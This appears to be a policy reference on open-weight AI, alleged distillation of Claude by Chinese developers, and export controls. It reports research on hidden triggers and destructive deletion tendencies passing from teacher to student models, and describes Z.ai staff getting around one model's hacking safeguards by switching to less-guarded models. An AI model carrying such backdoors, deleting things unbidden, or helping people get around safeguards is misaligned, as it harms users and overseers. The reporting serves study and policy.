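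Distillation passes some things to the student more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teachers on benchmark questions, then trained students on the teachers' output about other subjects. The students' benchmark scores improved through all four channels tested. A hidden trigger that made the teacher refuse requests passed only weakly through text, and more strongly when the student could learn from the teacher's probabilities. A distilled model may therefore do well on a public test even if its developer never trained it on the questions. This could be one reason open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones.

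Unsafe behaviors can also pass from a teacher model to its students. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports on teacher agents that tended to delete things. Students with 8 billion weights, the same size as their teacher, showed this tendency at a rate of 35.5%, against 1.2% normally. The rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs, so the effect is real but its size is hard to predict.

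A model's good behaviour passes to a student less reliably than its abilities do. According to *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026), a student can match its teacher's performance without taking on all of the teacher's behaviour. Filters that screen requests and answers don't pass to the student at all, because they are separate from the teacher model.

The student also has to be capable of learning what the teacher can do. *Rec-Distill* (2026) finds that distillation helps students of every size, but less carries over as the size gap between teacher and student grows. The paper covers systems that recommend products or videos, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

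### What did Anthropic and the US government allege?

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get round this and collect more than 16 million exchanges. It said it identified the companies through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", as Defense One (2026) reports.

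Anthropic later alleged much larger campaigns. In June it told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven companies. The daily averages below are its totals divided by the number of days.

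| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
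| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total given | |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so the increase probably includes many exchanges that Anthropic found only later.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If that is right, someone who tested a Kimi model through Moonshot's service could have been scoring Claude without knowing it. Tests on the published weights avoid this problem.

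The US government issued its first formal warning on 23 April, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He wrote that entities mainly based in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", but named no companies. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that a State Department cable soon named the three that Anthropic had accused. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named the same three companies and Alibaba, Z.ai and StepFun. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they also said the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness".

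These accusations are not fully independent of one another. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the main supporters of the government's investigation. Both compete with the accused companies, and Anthropic has long supported controls on chip exports to China. Still, Anthropic's claims are specific enough to be embarrassing if they were false, and Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models.

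### Why developers need to compare notes

A company blocked by one American model's safeguards can turn to another model. Anthropic says that before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, its staff gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Fable 5 because the safeguards got in the way. They then moved to an older Claude model and a rival developer's best model, which they considered less well guarded.

Anthropic says it passes technical signs of such campaigns to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Some of this exchange goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report from April that the members share little about distillation because they are unsure how much competition law allows. Kratsios promised in his memo to help companies coordinate. Just Security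 recommends a formal statement like the one American competition authorities issued in 2014, which said that their rules should not stop companies from exchanging information about cyberattacks.

### How did the accused respond?

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and none of the six companies named in September answered The Next Web's questions. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months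 after the article appeared.

The Chinese government replied at more length on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and pointed to how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. The spokesperson added that many American companies distil Chinese models.

Many American companies also defended distillation. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft open letter of 24 July signed by Meta, NVIDIA and many others, calls it a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. The letter asks policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation, and to deal with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". It does not mention Kimi or Moonshot, though an essay published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, reads it as rejecting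 the charge against Kimi K3. OpenAI signed the letter and two months later accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models.

The two sides therefore disagree less about distillation than it seems. Anthropic calls the method legitimate and distils its own models into cheaper ones. Kratsios has also praised legitimate distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Anthropic and Kratsios object to fake accounts, stolen credentials and broken terms of service. Those objections may be hard to turn into a lawsuit. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

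### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable 5?

On 22 July Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that officials had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that week that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* (The Next Web). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by 30 September OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

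The dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 shaped most of K3. Because of Lutnick's order, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3, and Moonshot must have started the main training of such a large model much earlier.

Fable 5's answers could still have helped late in K3's training. According to Caixin Global, the September advisory alleges that Moonshot used them in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come after the main training. This later training can improve a model a great deal, as it did when Moonshot turned K3 into the much stronger K3.1 Pro. But Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot as collecting answers mostly from Opus, an older line of Claude models, and mentions Fable 5 as a target only in Z.ai's case. K3 probably learned something from Claude, but the government has not published its evidence for the specific claim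 about Fable 5.

### How much of the catch-up does distillation explain?

Neither side has quantified how much Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, adds that one Chinese developer's gains then reach others, who can distil from its models. It also says the method saves scarce chips because American computers generate the data. The CEPA essay emphasizes the skill of Chinese researchers more and predicts that computing power will decide who leads from here. Just Security, which wants the companies punished, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how important distillation is to any of them.

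Distillation seems able to supplement ordinary training but not replace it, because it provides far less data. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges held 5,000 tokens, they would total about 755 billion tokens, or 2% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models. But a token of careful reasoning from a frontier model is far more useful for training than one from an average web page, so the exchanges could account for much more than 2% of a model's ability.

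Computing power doesn't explain everything either. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, yet Amazon's Ergo was much further behind the closed frontier at release than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have spent less on Ergo than it could have. But something other than chips is helping Moonshot, and it could be talent, distillation or both.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* looks for an answer in K3's scores, which were much weaker for writing exploits than on general tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers, so a model trained on Claude's output would see few of them. On this account, K3 is weak at writing exploits because it was trained on that output.

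Other evidence counts against The Decoder's explanation. In CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 was no further behind in hacking than in general ability, so at least one accused developer had no special weakness there. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. Filters on the teacher would then protect less than The Decoder's explanation implies. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, although Epoch AI's index places it lower. Z.ai had allegedly looked for a teacher that would answer hacking questions, so GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can work around one company's filters, not that distillation is unimportant.

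A developer could provide better evidence by training the same model twice, once with the collected answers and once without. Moonshot could do this for K3 but has no reason to publish the result. Anthropic says its own trials produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It has given no figures, and publishing them would help more than another count of fake accounts.

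Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to collect when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, which provides another test of whether distillation drives the catch-up. If it does, the accused companies should fall further behind in reasoning and long tasks over the following months, while developers such as Mistral and Amazon should not. The first result shows no slowdown, as K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier in November than K3 had been in July. But Moonshot may have collected its data before the change, so models released in the first half of 2027 will be more informative.

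Until then, the most reasonable estimate is that distillation shortens the lag for developers who could already train a strong model and does little for those who could not.

### Guarding the weights is not enough

As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic's weights stayed secure during these campaigns. The security duty in California's SB 53 covers unreleased weights but not a model's answers. The EU Code of Practice also covers unauthorised access to a model, which might include fake accounts but probably not SenseTime's alleged purchase of recorded conversations from resellers. A developer can therefore fully meet its duty to guard the weights while the model's abilities spread. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because the company sells the model's answers.

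Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the company providing access is best placed to stop distillation, because it sees the accounts, payments and patterns of questions. Restricting access seems to work, since Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected partners can use. But a developer can't restrict every model this way and stay in business, and Lawfare expects the grey market in access to persist because it is so profitable.

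Defences can also harm honest customers. The September advisory suggests that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. Identity checks for heavy users would be fairer, though resellers would try to get round them.

A regulator that relies on preparation time should also account for distillation. Other developers can start training their own models on a closed model's outputs the day it goes on public sale, so a period of restricted access, such as Mythos Preview had, gives defenders time before this starts. If a developer later publishes the weights of a model trained this way, an order to withdraw the original will not affect what the new model has learned.

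## Could governments or developers stop the open releases?

A government can stop its own companies from publishing their next models, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Chinese developers made six of the twelve large releases described earlier, American developers made five, and the French company Mistral made one. Most of the strongest were Chinese, so the decision to stop such releases lies largely with the Chinese government.

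### Why has Beijing allowed the releases?

The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, by law or by informal pressure. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) attribute the policy partly to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. When a Chinese company publishes weights, developers around the world improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it.

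Open releases also win influence abroad. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises to help developing countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that use Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them.

Chinese officials also see openness as a form of security. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication adds little danger, because few people have the computing power to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which has that power, already has better models. This is a good argument about rival states, but it is weaker for criminals, who can rent the computing power they need.

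On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai calling for more open source and for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster therefore thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the Chinese government to stop open releases, since it already watches the Chinese internet closely. A serious cyberattack, or a demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen, seems more likely to persuade it. If people blamed a Chinese model for a disaster, China's reputation could suffer as it did over Covid. Officials may also feel they can wait, because American models are ahead and new dangers should appear in those first. But waiting works only if American developers disclose the dangers promptly. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after a closed model reached its level, which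 leaves a government little time to notice a problem, agree on a response and stop a release.

### From three tiers to an export catalogue

Chinese scholars have proposed treating models differently according to how dangerous they are. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file it with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle keep core technology that affects national security closed, or open it only within strict limits.

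Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, this rule would already have barred the publication of GLM-5.2, which security companies use to find flaws.

In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak AI technology.

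On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft of new export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it adds 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. For a model that contains restricted technology, the treatment depends on how it leaves China:

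| Way of offering the model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| As a small version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Installed on a customer's computers | Needs an export licence |
| In the Chinese company's own overseas cloud | Can get an automatic licence |
| As newly published weights | Can get an automatic licence |
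| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The draft thus leaves past releases alone and makes new ones easy. A ministry spokesperson told journalists that an exporter with an automatic licence could in effect export as soon as it reported, according to *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界. The spokesperson said a company's own cloud gets easier treatment because its risks are relatively controllable. The ministry's reason for treating published weights the same way was to support open-source development. Controllable risk can't explain that treatment, because nobody controls the copies of published weights.

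The draft is stricter about some abilities. It would ban the export of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the banned items include core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data. An automatic licence presumably wouldn't cover a banned technology. It is unclear whether officials would apply the ban to a general-purpose model that is good at writing malicious code. If they did, they could stop a release like K3.1 Pro despite the favourable terms for open source.

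Exporters have had to register their exports since 16 October, and must continue until the final catalogue takes effect. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and changes of control to a foreign owner. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The ministry did not say that publishing weights requires registration, but an open licence permits use abroad, so a cautious developer would probably register.

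The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. In the meantime, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the registration duty began, so the draft did not end the releases.

Two American commentators disagree about where this leads. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, wrote two weeks before the draft that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the open releases but is not stopping them now. The draft fits Thorbecke's view better. But under a licensing system, the government learns which restricted models are about to come out, and officials could later make automatic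 licences harder to get without a new law. Fedasiuk may therefore still be right.

### What has Washington considered?

The United States can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so American officials have mostly looked for ways to discourage Americans from using them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

- The Commerce Department would put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which names organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.
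- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish a warning about Chinese developers.
- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. The Entity List would have been an awkward tool anyway, because it mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Axios's source still expected a listing to cut off American access in practice.

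Kimi K3 revived these plans in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent supported open-source models but threatened sanctions against any developer that had stolen American technology. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks discussing sanctions and trade bans. They set these measures aside for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the US had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

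The administration treats the review of new American models separately. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the secret framework for that review expressly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release.

By November officials were discussing a milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The plan would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to embarrass companies into switching without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

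Two days later, on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report singles out Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the programming tool Cursor. The committees recommend building American alternatives, finding out where Chinese models are in use, and punishing illicit distillation. They found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. Amazon published Ergo eleven days later, but it trailed K3.1 Pro on most tests.

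Congress has also considered tighter control of American models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would override state AI laws. Another bill would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

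### The industry letter and its critics

The threat of restrictions in July prompted Microsoft's open letter defending open weights. It had 235 signatories by August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back, but Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

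The Microsoft letter argues that open weights create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and app makers as well as model developers. A business can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only when it needs to. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, makes the same case more bluntly, saying that the leading closed developers already have a duopoly in revenue and want the government to eliminate their open competitors.

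Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. He expects a world dominated by them to end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. His argument has some merit, since a developer that spends billions on a model has only a few months to earn the money back before a similar one is free. Stout replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Closed developers have kept training stronger models through more than two years of large open releases, so the discouragement can't have been decisive yet, though it would grow if open models caught up faster.

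According to the letter, closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. They also let defenders run a model without a provider's filters blocking their requests, as Hugging Face found with GLM-5.2 in July.

Amodei accepts much of the letter's argument about competition and customers' control, but doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting a population takes years even at the speed of the Covid vaccine programme. The letter discusses cyberattacks but not biological weapons. Both sides could be right, the letter about cyberattacks and Amodei about biology, because a company can sometimes fix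 its software within days. But a policy on publishing weights has to deal with both risks, since the same file contains the model's programming and biology skills.

**Sovereignty.** Customers who hold the weights don't depend on one provider. This matters most to countries that can't build their own frontier models, and the American order that shut foreigners out of Fable 5 in June gave them a new reason to worry about that dependence. According to an essay in Just Security, if the United States shut down its open-weight developers, governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere would build on Chinese models instead.

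The House committees fear dependence in the other direction, of Americans on Chinese models. They compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and good enough, and which cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly apt, because a downloaded model keeps working without Moonshot's help. China can't switch it off, though it could withhold the next version. The committees' worry about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss. They found that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary tests may miss, and owning the weights doesn't protect a company from a flaw it can't find.

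### Testing before release

Amodei rejects a ban on Chinese models because law-abiding American businesses are not the ones most likely to misuse them. He asks instead for tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He and the letter's signatories disagree mainly about the tests. The signatories want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. For an open-weight model, evidence of such harm comes after people have copied the weights, so a rule adopted only after that evidence appears can affect only later releases.

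Mandatory tests would also be harder for open-weight models to pass than Amodei's even-handed wording suggests. A closed model can be tested with its filters on, but a sensible test of an open-weight model has to assume that someone will remove its refusals and retrain it, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. An open model would therefore often fail before an equally capable closed one. Anthropic, which sells closed models, would benefit from this, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accuse it of protecting its business. That is a reason to have someone independent design the tests, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Amodei also hopes that new training methods will make open-weight models safer.

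Other proposals take a similar approach. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would allow any model, including Chinese ones, into the American market if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes release in tiers, with developers allowed to open a model further as they show that doing so is safe.

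Tiered release has a clear advantage over a fixed rule for all open weights because it leaves the many harmless models alone, but it depends heavily on where regulators set the threshold. CNAS warns that a model that passes a badly set threshold spreads worldwide, and anyone can then adapt it for harm. Regulators would also have to allow for improvements after release. For example, a regulator could have judged hacking skills acceptable in Kimi K3, which became the starting point for the much more capable K3.1 Pro, and approved its release.

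Laboratory trials of whether a model helps people make a pathogen could take months, whereas Moonshot published its weights within two weeks of each launch. A workable system would probably require developers to offer a model only as a service for a minimum period before publishing its weights, so that testers could examine it while the weights could still be withheld.

### How far would a restriction reach?

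The options differ in which releases they could prevent, and none of them can recall existing copies.

| Measure | New American weights | New Chinese weights | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US forbids its developers to publish | Stop | Continue | Keep working |
| The US forbids its companies to use Chinese models | Continue | Continue, with fewer American customers | Law-abiding American companies drop the Chinese ones |
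| China refuses licences for new weights | Continue | Stop | Keep working |
| The US tightens chip controls | Continue | Come more slowly, if the controls work | Become harder to run on a large scale in China |
| The US, China and the EU agree on a limit | Stop above the limit | Stop above the limit | Keep working |

An American ban on publishing weights would not remove the most capable downloadable model, K3.1 Pro, because it is Chinese. A ban on using Chinese models would at most reduce dependence on them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* predicts that such a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, since companies can keep the weights on their own machines.

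A Chinese ban would have more effect. On the index that Raschka uses, closed models reached the level of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, around 9 June 2026 and that of the Chinese model K3.1 Pro on 1 September. Without Chinese weights, the best open-weight model would therefore have been 84 days further behind the closed frontier. The effect might be larger, because some American companies publish weights partly to compete with Chinese ones. It might be smaller if Meta or Amazon released a stronger open-weight model.

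Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Downloads aren't one of them, because no official reviews what users download from Hugging Face. Another essay in Just Security points out that controls on open models would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse.

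Chips are a better chokepoint because they are physical goods made by a few manufacturers. Amodei calls limits on chips the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the United States, and expects such limits to slow the training of models that American law doesn't cover. However, a shortage of chips may be one reason Chinese companies publish weights, so tighter limits could make their models weaker but the companies even more inclined to release them. Tighter limits are probably still worthwhile for reducing misuse, because delaying dangerous abilities gives defenders more time, whatever the developer's reasons for publishing.

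Developers can also restrict releases voluntarily. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed earlier in 2026, probably for commercial reasons. With Qwen 3.8, it went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models and asked companies that host them for a share of their revenue. Safety commitments can be just as temporary. Moonshot tried to keep K3.1 Pro's hacking skills within the range of models that people could already download. Under that standard, a single rival release with stronger hacking skills raises the limit for everyone.

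### Could the main AI powers agree on a limit?

An agreement could start with few members. All twelve of the large releases came from developers in the United States, China or France, and the EU can already legally restrict a dangerous model under Article 93. Amodei says safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China has as much to fear from a pandemic as anyone else.

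In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. When the Chinese Commerce Ministry presented its draft catalogue, it called for talks on the spread of AI technology and on loss of control, according to 谢 and 黄's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. These are signs of some interest, but neither government has publicly offered to limit open weights by treaty.

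A limit on publishing models would be easier to check than a limit on training them, which a government could do in secret. The difficulty would be agreeing beforehand on tests and a threshold. China would also give up more than the United States, because its leading companies rely on open weights to reach foreign users, while American ones mostly sell closed models. Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to chips, which Amodei and many American officials want to refuse.

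Even if every developer agreed to stop publishing weights, the models people can download could still improve. If all developers had stopped on 3 December 2026, when the open-weight lag was 93 days, the lag would be 275 days by 3 June 2027, which would give defenders much more warning of new abilities. But people who already had K3.1 Pro could keep training it, as Moonshot did with K3, and add better tools. Someone could also steal a closed model and publish it.

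An agreement to stop open releases would also need more members over time. Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation, as DeepSeek did with V3, so companies in more countries will be able to reach any fixed capability threshold. The governments of countries where frontier models are trained today could therefore delay the open release of models with a particular dangerous ability, perhaps for years if they acted before anyone had released one, but they would have to keep bringing in new governments to make the delay last.

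## Which indicators would show that the premise has failed?

Regulators whose rules rest on the premise need to notice when it stops being true, preferably before an attack makes it obvious. Military planners and safety engineers approach the same problem by listing the assumptions a plan depends on, choosing an observable sign for each, and continuing to check those signs.

### Two methods for watching assumptions

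Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out a method that RAND developed for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead just as the Cold War ended. It has five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could break within the planning period.
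3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true or bring about its failure.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Planners using this method consider what could happen rather than predict what will. During the Cold War, for example, the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy had overrun Europe, if the Europeans had asked the Army to leave, or if the threat had disappeared. The threat did disappear, although planners would not have picked that as the most plausible of the three.

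A signpost has to be clear and hard to fake. Clear signposts are rarer than they seem. One group of planners imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues concluded that even seven UN interventions in a row would not have proved that this had happened. A signpost also has to come early. When Shell considered building a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic, it assumed that gas prices would hold. Better relations between the Soviet Union and NATO could have opened European markets to cheap Soviet gas, so Shell needed to watch for political change in the Soviet Union, which would come before any fall in the price.

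*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) adapts these ideas to industrial and transport accidents. A leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption behind a system's safety has failed or become dangerously weak. In 1984, a gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An audit two years earlier had found many safety devices broken or inadequate, but the company never made sure that anyone fixed them. The plant had also turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning.

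Leveson advises against estimating how likely an assumption is to fail. Engineers put the chance of one kind of battery failure on the Boeing 787 at one in ten million flight hours, and it happened twice in the first 52,000. It is better to ask whether a failure is plausible during the system's lifetime. If it is, the people in charge should record the assumption, how and when they will check it, and what they will do if it fails.

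The list of signs should also be short. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month just before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped predict the loss. Researchers using a method related to Leveson's identified 43 warning signs for a water treatment plant, and the managers adopted 14.

### Turning the premise into a checklist

Each of the premise's three assumptions could plausibly fail within the next two years, if it hasn't already. A leading developer could publish the weights of its best model, an employee or intruder could copy those of a closed model, or the most dangerous model of its kind could belong to a company that a given regulator cannot compel.

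Dewar and colleagues found technological change easier to track than political change, because planners can see a new technology demonstrated and know roughly how long it takes to reach the field. Dangerous AI abilities can be tracked similarly. Once a closed model demonstrates an ability, the lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough date for its arrival in open-weight models. Whether a developer stays answerable is harder to track because it depends more on politics. Theft is harder still, because it can come as a surprise, as anti-tank weapons did to planners in the 1973 Arab–Israeli War.

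Nine indicators seem enough to cover the three assumptions. NTIA proposed leading indicators in 2024 but set no levels for them, and the EU Code has only one built-in comparison. Each indicator here has a level that counts as failure. **These levels are this reference's own proposals, not official standards**, and a regulator with better information might choose others. It should choose them in advance and keep them fixed, so that nobody loosens a level as an indicator approaches it.

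The wording of a level matters too. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Constantin took "absolute frontier" to mean the limit of what freely available models can do, but it could also mean the limit of what any model can do, including closed ones. Under the second reading, an open-weight model could become far more dangerous without breaking the promise.

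A regulator should check the indicators every three months and again whenever a leading developer launches a model. The twelve days between K3.1 Pro's launch and the publication of its weights could fall entirely between two quarterly checks. Surveys of the field also go out of date quickly. Six weeks after the first draft of its 2026 report, Mozilla noted that a major American developer had returned to open weights and that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

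### Are the weights unpublished?

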